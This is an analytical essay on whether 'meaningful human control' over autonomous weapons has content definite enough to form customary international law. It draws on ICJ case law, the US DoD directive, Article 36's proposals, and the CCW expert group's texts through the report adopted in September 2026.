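# Is there agreed content to "meaningful human control" sufficient for a customary rule?

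## What a customary rule is and how definite its content must be

In the international debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" is the idea that people must keep real control over the use of force even when a machine can select and attack targets by itself. Nearly every state endorses that idea in some form. Does this agreement amount to a rule that binds states without a treaty, and if so, what does the rule require?

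Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, reported that the lack of opposition had led some writers to call the principle customary law, either newly formed or already existing but newly recognized. She also found no consensus on what it required. One state might take it to mean that a person approves every attack, another that a person watches and can veto, and a third that a person wrote the program.

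An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to such weapons as it does to any other. Its main rules on attacks are distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets; proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain; and precautions, which requires feasible steps to spare civilians. None of these rules expressly specifies how much control a person must keep over a weapon.

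States have argued about meaningful human control mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, followed by a standing Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that is also open to NGOs and states outside the treaty. The group's latest mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Opening the last session under that mandate, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the group's task was to do this, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

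The group agreed on a report in September 2026. But *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban at the treaty's review conference in November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. So there is no treaty on human control and no agreed plan to write one. Unless a duty of human control already follows from IHL, custom is the way it could bind states now.

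### Practice and acceptance as law

Customary law is unwritten. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, explained how to identify such a rule in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The conclusions are non-binding guidance, but the Commission adopted them on second reading after governments had commented, and they closely follow the Court's case law.

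To identify a customary rule, lawyers examine what states do and whether they do it because they believe the law obliges or entitles them to. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Both practice and belief are necessary. States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this does not establish a customary rule because they feel no legal duty to do so. The Commission dismisses belief without practice as "mere aspiration". Each element must be proved separately, although the same document can sometimes be evidence of both.

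The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. It need not be universal, and it need not be old, though some time has to pass. Particular weight falls on "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity. For autonomous weapons that presumably means the states that build and use them, and perhaps also the states on whose territory they strike. (For foreign investment, the Commission counts both the countries that export capital and those that receive it, and it warns against equating "specially affected" with "powerful".)

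State practice includes statements as well as acts, so a diplomat's statement in Geneva is relevant. Deliberate abstention also counts, and for a prohibition it may be most of the available evidence. If states refrain from fielding weapons beyond human control, a lawyer still has to ask whether they do so because they think the law forbids them or because the weapons do not yet work well enough. Armed forces also keep much of what they do with their weapons secret, and secret conduct does not count toward custom until other states learn of it.

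Only states, and in some cases international organisations, make custom, but the phrase "meaningful human control" owes much of its currency to Article 36, a British NGO. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". Under the Commission's conclusions, such an appeal is not practice, though states' responses to it may be.

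Acceptance as law seems the harder element to show here. States must act from a sense of legal right or obligation, not from courtesy, convenience or political expediency, or merely to comply with a treaty or domestic law. If a defence ministry's own regulations require an operator to supervise every launch, that is some evidence of practice, but it does not show what the ministry thinks international law requires. The clearest evidence is a public statement that custom requires or forbids the conduct. A statement that no such rule exists can cancel the effect of practice that conforms to the proposed rule. Acceptance must be broad and representative, with little or no objection.

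### Conference texts and objecting states

Most of what states have agreed about autonomous weapons is in meeting documents, so the Commission's conclusion 12 is important here. It covers resolutions, decisions and other acts of international organisations and intergovernmental conferences, whatever they are called and whether or not they are binding. Such a text cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence of one and can encourage a practice that later becomes law.

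The strength of a text as evidence that states accept a rule as law depends first on its wording, including whether it refers to international law and which terms the negotiators chose or avoided. It also depends on the negotiations, the statements made around adoption, and the degree of support. A state's dissociation from a consensus is evidence against acceptance. Disagreement over one aspect of a text may show that states do not accept that aspect as law, even if they accept the rest.

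On this scale the Geneva texts are at some disadvantage. The Commission gives less weight to bodies with limited membership than to the UN General Assembly, and the 128 parties, though they include the major military powers, are well short of the Assembly's 193 members. The mandate is a bigger problem, because a delegation can accept a sentence as a possible element of a future instrument without accepting it as existing law. This problem does not affect passages that merely restate IHL, since delegations already regard those obligations as binding.

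Under Conclusion 15, a state that objects to a customary rule while the rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as the state maintains its objection. Such a state is called a persistent objector. Its objection must be clear, and other states must know of it. According to the United Nations commentary, if a significant number of states object, there is no general practice accepted as law and therefore no customary rule.

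A vague formula makes it hard to tell whether a state has accepted a rule or objected to it. A state that welcomes "human control" but rejects another state's reading of the phrase has not clearly objected to anything or clearly accepted that reading.

### North Sea Continental Shelf

The Commission does not list definiteness as an element of a customary rule. It accepts that a rule may exist while states dispute its precise content, for example whether a particular formulation matches the rule or whether the rule has exceptions. The need for definite content follows from the requirement of consistency, because conduct has to be consistent with something. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, which the Commission cites, the Court concluded that a ten-mile limit for closing off bays had not become general law because some states had adopted it and others had adopted different limits.

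*North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1969, gives the fullest treatment of the problem. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands could not agree how to divide the seabed off their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, which run equally far from the nearest points of two coasts. Where a coast curves inward, as Germany's does, the lines on either side converge and leave the state in the middle a small share.

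Denmark and the Netherlands relied on Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf. As the International Court of Justice summarised their reading, states that had not agreed on another method had to draw an equidistance line unless "special circumstances" existed. West Germany was not bound by the convention, so the two governments argued, among other things, that the provision had since become a customary rule that bound West Germany.

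The Court agreed that a treaty provision can turn into custom, but it would not lightly find that this had happened. The provision would first have to be, at least potentially, "of a fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could form the basis of a general rule of law. Considered in the abstract, equidistance might pass. In the form it took in Article 6, the Court had three doubts:

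- The drafters had put a duty to reach agreement first and equidistance only second, which the Court thought an unusual preface to a general rule.
- The exception for special circumstances was the subject of "very considerable, still unresolved controversies as to the exact meaning and scope".
- States could make reservations to Article 6, whereas customary rules must bind all states equally.

The Court did not explain why the controversy over special circumstances counted against the rule, but one can reconstruct the reasoning. Any surveyor can check whether a line is equidistant, but the obligation was to use equidistance *unless* special circumstances existed. If states disagree about when the exception applies, they also disagree about when the line is compulsory. A state that departs from the line can always plead special circumstances, and its neighbours have no shared standard for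 calling the departure a breach, so each state decides for itself when it is bound.

The Court wrote that the controversies over meaning "must raise further doubts", but it did not call them fatal, and it went on to examine state practice. That practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform "in the sense of the provision invoked", and it had to show that states recognised a legal obligation. The parties had cited some fifteen delimitations. Over half the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably applying the treaty. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the other states believed custom compelled them. Because the claim would have failed on this ground too, the judgment does not establish that a dispute over meaning defeats a customary rule by itself.

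The Court's reasoning applies to weapons only by analogy, because it concerned how a treaty article might become custom, and no treaty article on human control exists. But the uncertainty about "meaningful human control" is probably a greater obstacle to a customary rule, because it concerns the obligation itself, while the uncertainty in Article 6 concerned an exception.

The best reply comes from the same judgment. After rejecting equidistance, the Court held that customary law still governed the boundary and required the three states to negotiate in earnest and apply equitable principles. "Equitable" is hardly more exact than "meaningful", yet the Court called these requirements "actual rules of law", binding on states for all delimitations. It found them in the legal views that states had held since the doctrine of the continental shelf began. The factors for applying them included geology,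 geography and the unity of mineral deposits. The International Court of Justice (1969) conceded that such criteria were "not entirely precise" but still thought them an adequate basis for decision.

So loose wording cannot be the only defect. One plausible way to reconcile the two halves of the judgment is that states had accepted equity as an open standard to be worked out case by case, but were still arguing over what "special circumstances" meant. The Court did not draw that distinction explicitly, and it is not obvious whether human control is more like equity or more like "special circumstances".

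### Contradictory and imperfect practice

An older case shows how agreement on a general idea can fail to support a specific rule. In January 1949 Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician accused of military rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia claimed that, under a custom among Latin American states, it could decide alone, with binding effect on Peru, that his offence was political and so qualified him for asylum.

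In the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950), Colombia had to prove a constant and uniform usage but failed to do so. It cited many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and governments had respected it. But it did not show that states in those cases had invoked the particular power it was claiming, or that they had exercised it as a right and respected it as a duty. Official views shifted from one occasion to the next. Two conventions dealt with the power, but one had at most eleven ratifications and the other had two. The Court found "so much uncertainty and contradiction" that it could discern no usage accepted as law.

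That custom was regional, but the Commission uses the case to illustrate the general method, and the parallel with weapons is close. If many armed forces keep people in charge of their weapons, that practice supports human control in a broad sense, but it does not establish whether custom requires approval of each attack, a power of veto, or something weaker.

States do not have to follow a rule perfectly for it to be customary, however. When Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, the International Court of Justice (1986) had to identify the customary rules against force and intervention, which states had not always followed. The Court required states' conduct to be generally consistent with the rule, not in "absolutely rigorous conformity" with it, and required that states generally treat departures as breaches rather than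 as signs of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception within the rule also confirms the rule.

Disagreement over the exact scope of the prohibition did not invalidate it either. The Court itself settled one disputed point, holding that arming another state's rebels is not an "armed attack", though it may well be unlawful intervention. But the Court would not accept the two governments' shared view of the content of custom without confirmation in state practice.

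This tolerance presupposes a rule whose core is known. Suppose a state fields a weapon that selects targets unsupervised for days, and claims that the programmers exercised all the human control required. If custom requires a person to approve each attack, the state has broken the rule, and its defence arguably confirms that some control is compulsory. But if states never settled what control means, the same conduct is evidence for a different and much weaker rule. The *Nicaragua* test cannot be used to distinguish these cases until someone has established what the rule requires.

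Three questions therefore need answering about human control over weapons. The first is whether states use the same words for the human role. The second is whether states that use the same words mean the same thing by them, closely enough to tell compliance from breach. The third is whether they regard that meaning as law already in force, or only as sound policy and material for a treaty they have not yet agreed to write.

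## Three ways of naming the human role: control, judgment and interaction

Many states describe the human role as meaningful human control, while the United States speaks of appropriate levels of human judgment. The Geneva group wrote about human-machine interaction when it needed a principle that every delegation could accept. Shared or differing wording does not establish whether states demand the same thing, so each formula has to be tested by applying it to actual weapons.

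### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that fires based on its own sensors, without human approval, and had called this "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system assessed the law of war properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the NGO Article 36, compared the two statements. A promise of human control excludes very little, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no person sets any parameters. Article 36 asked Britain to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

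It gave three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects in that place. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several target objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

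In a background paper for a Geneva expert meeting, Article 36 (2016) gave a legal reason for insisting on human control over individual attacks. IHL addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people, who must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances of the time. If a commander could treat a week of machine operations across a province as one attack, a single judgment at the start would cover every strike in it. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the concept of an attack in this way until legal judgment became meaningless.

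The same paper expanded the requirements into four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the objective, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgment and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- a framework of accountability, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon

The paper also concluded that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce human control. This matters for weapons that search, but the paper did not say how large an area or how long a period is too much.

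Article 36 conceded that "meaningful" was as vague as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" until someone defined the control required. It still preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. The NGO presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a debate, not as the debate's conclusion. That was a reasonable aim for a campaigner, but it makes the phrase harder to read as a finished rule.

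UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that people were using the phrase without its ending, "over individual attacks", so that it could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016) took it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. The British government had its own idea of plain "human control". In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated Lord Astor's pledge, acknowledged that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, and said that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 had said two months earlier that setting parameters was clearly not enough.

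Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, have made the most detailed attempt to give the phrase content. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*, published in 2019, they called the requirement "little more than an empty box". Their remedy was to stop looking for one amount of control that suits every weapon. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguished five levels:

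- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks within a mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2021) sets out the fuller version of the model, which derives the required level of human control from three roles a person must fill. The person must catch failures that would harm civilians, be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and be the moral agent who takes decisions over life. L1 or L2 is the default for every weapon. A lower level of control is acceptable only where states have agreed an exception, framed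 as an if-then rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all raise the level of control required. L5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

The model gives "meaningful human control" much more content, but the two scholars supplied that content themselves. They offered the model as the basis for a treaty and noted that the Dutch government read the same phrase quite differently, as satisfied when commanders exercise control at the planning stage.

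### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is older than Article 36's. It comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), an internal directive on autonomy in weapons, and the revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats it. Both texts require designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise this judgment when force is used. An official described the revision in a Department of Defense news report as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for missing the chance to clear up the original's ambiguities.

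The sentence imposes a design duty on the people who build and buy weapons, and it takes effect years before any attack. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive's other requirements are fairly concrete. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

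According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the standard of "appropriate" human judgment still has no agreed definition, and a 2016 US statement described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The United States therefore favoured the word for the same vagueness that led Article 36 to avoid it.

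The directive does not explain why it uses the word "judgment", but the United States did so in a working paper for the GGE in 2018. It argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever strike the machine recommended. The United States was concerned with whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Manual control can do this, but so can a weapon that finds its own target accurately.

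It is uncertain whether the text will last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days. The instruction refers to respect for "the chain of command and operational authorities" but not to human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy. Congress may still write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included it in its draft defence bill, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the draft does not detail what that judgment would look like.

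### Human-machine interaction

Human-machine interaction is the only one of the three formulas that states wrote together. The GGE adopted a first set of guiding principles in 2018 and added principle (c), on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW parties endorsed the full list of eleven that November. Under principle (c), this interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle" of a weapon, and it "should ensure" that the potential use of the weapon complies with international law, particularly IHL. The quality and extent of the interaction depend on factors including the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon.

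No official explanation accompanied the term "interaction". It probably appealed to delegations because it avoids a choice between control and judgment. Both are forms of interaction, as are writing the software, testing it and training the crew. Delegations had not abandoned the other terms. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a draft of the group's 2019 report that calls human judgment "essential" for compliance with international law. But principle (c) does not require judgment, or any other particular form of interaction, at any particular stage, and it does not say who must interact. It specifies only the result, lawful use, which IHL already required.

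Principle (b) is firmer than principle (c) because it uses "must" rather than "should". Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and this applies across the weapon's whole life cycle. Responsibility is not the same as control, however, because a state can hold a commander answerable for launching a weapon that nobody could steer or recall afterwards. Together, the two principles require that some human answer for the decision to use force and that human involvement at some stage make the use lawful. They leave open whether anyone must be involved between launch and impact.

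The group's next reports added little. The conclusions of the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) do not mention control, judgment or interaction. They state that the humans responsible for "the planning and conducting of attacks" must comply with IHL, which ties the duty to people and to attacks, as Article 36 had wanted. They do not specify what those people must know or be able to do. The options delegations had discussed ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

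The 2023 report was more substantial. It accepted that control with regard to these weapons is needed to uphold compliance with IHL, and it listed measures that states should take "when necessary": limiting the types of target, limiting the duration, area and scale of the operation, and training operators. These measures are practical and close to the factors in Article 36's 2016 paper. The report gave no figures for them and left each state to decide when they are necessary.

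### A missile defence and a searching munition

Suppose a warship's crew sets its air defence to automatic because incoming missiles will arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to approve every shot. The system then detects each missile and fires at it.

All three formulas permit this, but for different reasons. The US directive goes furthest to accommodate it. It allows crewed ships to use operator-supervised weapons against objects to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks", and exempts such weapons from the senior review. Lawful use satisfies principle (c), because the crew's training and its decision to switch the system on both count as interaction.

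Article 36's requirements apply to defensive fire because IHL treats it as an attack. The 2013 paper mentioned ship-mounted anti-missile systems and reported the usual argument for them, that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the system runs. A crew that switches the system on at a warning and off again afterwards has the required information and takes the required positive action. If the crew leaves it on automatic throughout a long patrol, it becomes hard to describe everything the system shoots at as one attack.

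Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a power to abort, L4, for defences that fire only at objects, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. But they allow such exceptions only by international agreement, and states have made none. Taken literally, their default would forbid a type of weapon whose lawfulness, by their own account, has gone undisputed. They plainly do not intend that; they want states to write the exception down. A veto may also give little control to an operator who has only a second or two to use it. They themselves warn that supervising decisions taken at superhuman speed can leave only an illusion of control, though they had offensive weapons in mind.

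The agreement does not extend to a munition that circles over a wide area for hours after an operator launches it and dives on the first thing that matches a target profile. Israel's Harpy NG comes close to this, since it can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours and needs no human action after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the Harpy as the standard example of a problem. After launch, civilians may enter the area or the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital, and no one is in a position to notice. Their model would require a person to choose the target. Article 36's elements also count against the Harpy, but less decisively. A munition that destroys itself on one target makes only one attack, so the bar on multiple attacks does not cover it. The objection must instead be that the operator's information was hours old and covered too wide an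 area, and that no one could intervene. Without a threshold, a defender can reply that the area was empty desert and the target profile very narrow.

The US directive does not prohibit the weapon. It requires senior approval, testing, and confidence that the munition will keep to the time and area the commander intends. A nine-hour search of the whole district stays within those limits if that is what the commander intends. Officials might refuse approval, but the directive leaves that decision to them.

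Under principle (c), whether a particular launch is permitted depends on IHL, and states disagree about how much human involvement IHL requires. Under the 2023 report, a state would consider a shorter flight, a smaller area or a narrower list of targets, but it could launch the munition unchanged if it judged these limits unnecessary.

If the munition instead sent its operator a picture and waited for approval, the formulas would converge, because the case is much easier under all of them. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as working roughly this way. They can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the operator makes the final decision to engage. So the dispute is about weapons that select a target after the last human decision, and about how old and how general that decision may be.

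### Wording and substance

Some of the disagreement over terms is only about wording. Article 36 held that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The United States held that the same person may have control but is not exercising judgment. Both find that arrangement inadequate. The adjectives are also similar in meaning, since Amoroso and Tamburrini's "meaningful" control varies with the weapon and its use, much as "appropriate" judgment does. They wrote that adopting the 2012 directive's policy as a legal yardstick would "go a long way" towards meaningful human control.

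They objected to senior US officials being able to override the policy, and this difference is substantive. In their model an exception needs the agreement of other states, while under the directive the state that wants the weapon also decides whether the human role is adequate. The other substantive difference is timing. Article 36 ties the human decision to each attack, whereas the directive ties it to the weapon's design and its users' intentions, and principle (c) allows it at any stage.

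These differences do not match the terms that states use. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Dutch position, control at the planning stage is enough, and the weapon may act without restraint once deployed. A carefully planned Harpy mission would then be under meaningful human control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves reject. The Dutch government uses Article 36's phrase, but its position is closer to the Pentagon's than to Article 36's. A state's endorsement of "meaningful human control" in Geneva therefore does not show whether it would permit such a mission.

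## What states agreed in the Geneva text of 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the Geneva group tried to agree on one sentence about the human role and on a list of measures to give it practical meaning. The chair, In den Bosch, revised a draft, the "rolling text", after each round of comments. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation that let a phrase stand in an early version had not thereby accepted it. Only the text of 4 September 2026 has the agreement of the whole group.

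### The wording from version to version

The group's phrase for the human role changed four times.

| Version | Phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, rolling text | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" (as reported) | |
| November 2024, rolling text | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | "control" replaces "involvement" |
| December 2025, rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "judgement" comes first |
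| July 2026, draft final report | "human judgement and control" | "context-appropriate" goes |
| 4 September 2026, adopted report | "control and human judgement" | "human" no longer precedes "control" |

Many delegations saw even the early versions as a retreat from "meaningful human control". In March 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia called the older phrase vague. It accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as a pragmatic compromise, but added that it was not an existing norm of IHL. Sweden liked the compromise because it reflected the need for both meaningful control and flexibility. Sierra Leone wanted to go back to "meaningful" if "context-appropriate" did not win consensus.

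South Korea saw no consensus on the compromise either. It preferred "control and human judgment", a wording it attributed to the United States, and offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative. The group eventually used both terms with "judgement" first, as the chair had done in a 2025 background paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The American wording came up again in the last week of the talks.

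### The dispute over word order

In "human judgement and control", "human" modifies both nouns, but in "control and human judgement", read strictly, it modifies only "judgement". In den Bosch proposed changing the first wording to the second in the final week, and delegations argued about it at length. The United Nations transcript of that debate is the best guide to what they thought the words meant.

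Israel welcomed the change because it had objected that readers might take the joined phrase to require continuous human control while a weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the change for a different reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, and that others lie in how armed forces govern their people and equipment. In its view, the judgment that applies the law must remain human.

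Pakistan replied that only a human sets the area, the duration and the target profile, so plain "control" in the text could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Finland came close to that reading later in the same meeting, when it observed that every weapon passes a point after which no person can call off the attack, but an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence still can.

The dispute over grammar reflected a disagreement about when people must be able to exercise judgment. Ireland had proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation of the system. Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no operator could usefully intervene. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not mean constant control, only that if the law requires a fresh judgment at some point, someone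 must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway also objected to a clause in the chair's draft because it seemed to make a determination before activation sufficient. Israel objected to the same clause because it might require a human determination for each use.

The delegations also disagreed about the list of practical measures that followed, such as limits on targets, area and duration. Canada said that the measures depend on context and are not cumulative obligations. Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Panama said that human control was neither new nor vague, since states had discussed it for more than ten years, and that without it nobody could establish who was legally responsible for a violation. But the statements made that afternoon showed that states still disagreed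 about what human control required.

The positions on the phrase were a poor guide to the positions on the measures. China wanted human control at the core of the paragraph and backed a return to "human judgment and control". Yet it asked the group to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and to keep only the one on types of target. The United States, which had favoured the weaker phrase, asked for firmer language on one measure: it was not enough that people *can* limit a weapon's effects, because the rules on attacks require them to do so where necessary. It listed three measures as always needed:

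- using the weapon within a responsible chain of command
- assessing its anticipated effects
- limiting harm to civilians

Feasibility would affect how thorough each of these had to be, but not whether it was needed. The United States treated intervention and deactivation differently, as measures that are sometimes not feasible at all.

The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, Russia described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL and said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of that control for themselves (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). On that view, a state can endorse human control without accepting any particular measure, and no other state can say that it has fallen short.

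### What the adopted text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises the systems it covers as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The paragraph excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and time.

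Shortly before adoption, In den Bosch explained the group's understanding of this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the machine selects which members of the class to hit, the weapon falls within the characterisation. This is one of the clearest distinctions in the text because it depends on who picks the individual target.

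In his EJIL: Talk! post, the international lawyer Aurel Sari found the paragraph a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon without being necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought "operating together" conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubted it. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find and confirm a target may change from one attack to the next, and the boundaries of the "weapon system" change with them. Because the test is capability, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon if it could merely send data to one, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. Sari's post concerns the characterisation, but his point also affects human control, because a duty to control a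 system is hard to apply when nobody can say in advance what the system consists of.

### What paragraph 36 requires

The content of paragraph 36 changed between drafts. In the draft of July 2026 it was the general sentence on human judgement and control. In the chair's revision of 3 September that sentence was paragraph 35, the contextual factors were in paragraph 36 and the measures were in paragraph 37. The measures appear to have moved up to paragraph 36 by the evening of 4 September, since a statement by Türkiye cited 36(d) on changes to a weapon's mission.

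The fullest published summary of the adopted measures appears in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States are to operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and to place appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the geographical area. As far as feasible, they are also to ensure that someone can stop or disable the weapon.

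The text also includes, in 36(d), a rule about mission parameters, the limits that people set before launch. Under the draft of 3 September, a human had to make or authorise any material change to them. Türkiye's recorded understanding was that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised. Other parts of the report deal with biased data and with automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

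It is unclear how binding the measures were meant to be, and the chair seems to have wanted it that way. Norway praised his proposed opening line for the list because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Shortly before adoption, Türkiye named paragraphs that used the word "must". It included the one on legal reviews of weapons but not paragraph 36, though it did not say these were the only ones. The chair, In den Bosch, later told the preparatory meeting that the report contained a *requirement* of control and human judgment. Because of this ambiguity, Canada and Bangladesh could both join the consensus and each keep its own reading of the list.

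The group also dropped a good deal on the way:

- On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.
- An earlier version limited the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. Nigeria, Norway and others asked the chair to restore this limit, but it is not among the adopted measures that 日本時事新聞 lists.
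- Another earlier version confined the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, as opposed to objects like a house that become targets only through their use or location. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for its return without apparent success.
- The chair's draft in the final week called for deactivation "in a timely manner". The United States objected that IHL sets no abstract time limits and proposed "to the extent feasible", which is close to what the group adopted.

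In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) had also valued a prohibition on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. 日本時事新聞 reported that, after the session, the ICRC noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. After the session, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

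The removal of the limit on engagements probably matters most for human control. A cap on the number of engagements allowed before a person must authorise more would have turned Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks into a rule that outsiders could check. The phrase "scale of operation" covers the same issue, as Norway conceded, but it specifies no number and does not require states to count attacks.

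### The missile defence and the searching munition

The adopted text barely restricts the warship whose crew sets its air defence to automatic. If the system can hit only missiles, it may fall outside paragraph 25, since destroying a missile does not ordinarily kill anyone. If it can also hit crewed aircraft, that capability brings it within the paragraph, even though it was bought to stop missiles. The measures are then easy to meet, because the crew acts under a commander, confines the system to incoming threats around the ship, and can switch it off. Nobody has to be able to stop each shot, because intervening within a few seconds is not feasible.

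A crew that leaves the system on automatic throughout a long patrol is harder to judge. The text calls for an appropriate limit on duration, but "appropriate" may mean an hour to one navy and a month to another. The number of engagements would have been a natural test here.

The searching munition falls within paragraph 25 because the operator names a class of target and the machine selects the individual target. If the operator had chosen a particular radar and the time of the attack, the munition would have fallen outside that paragraph. Paragraph 36 requires the state to limit the target type, area and duration. An operator who launches the Harpy NG at radars in an assigned area for nine hours has limited all three. If the munition has no radio link, the state can say that recalling it was not feasible.

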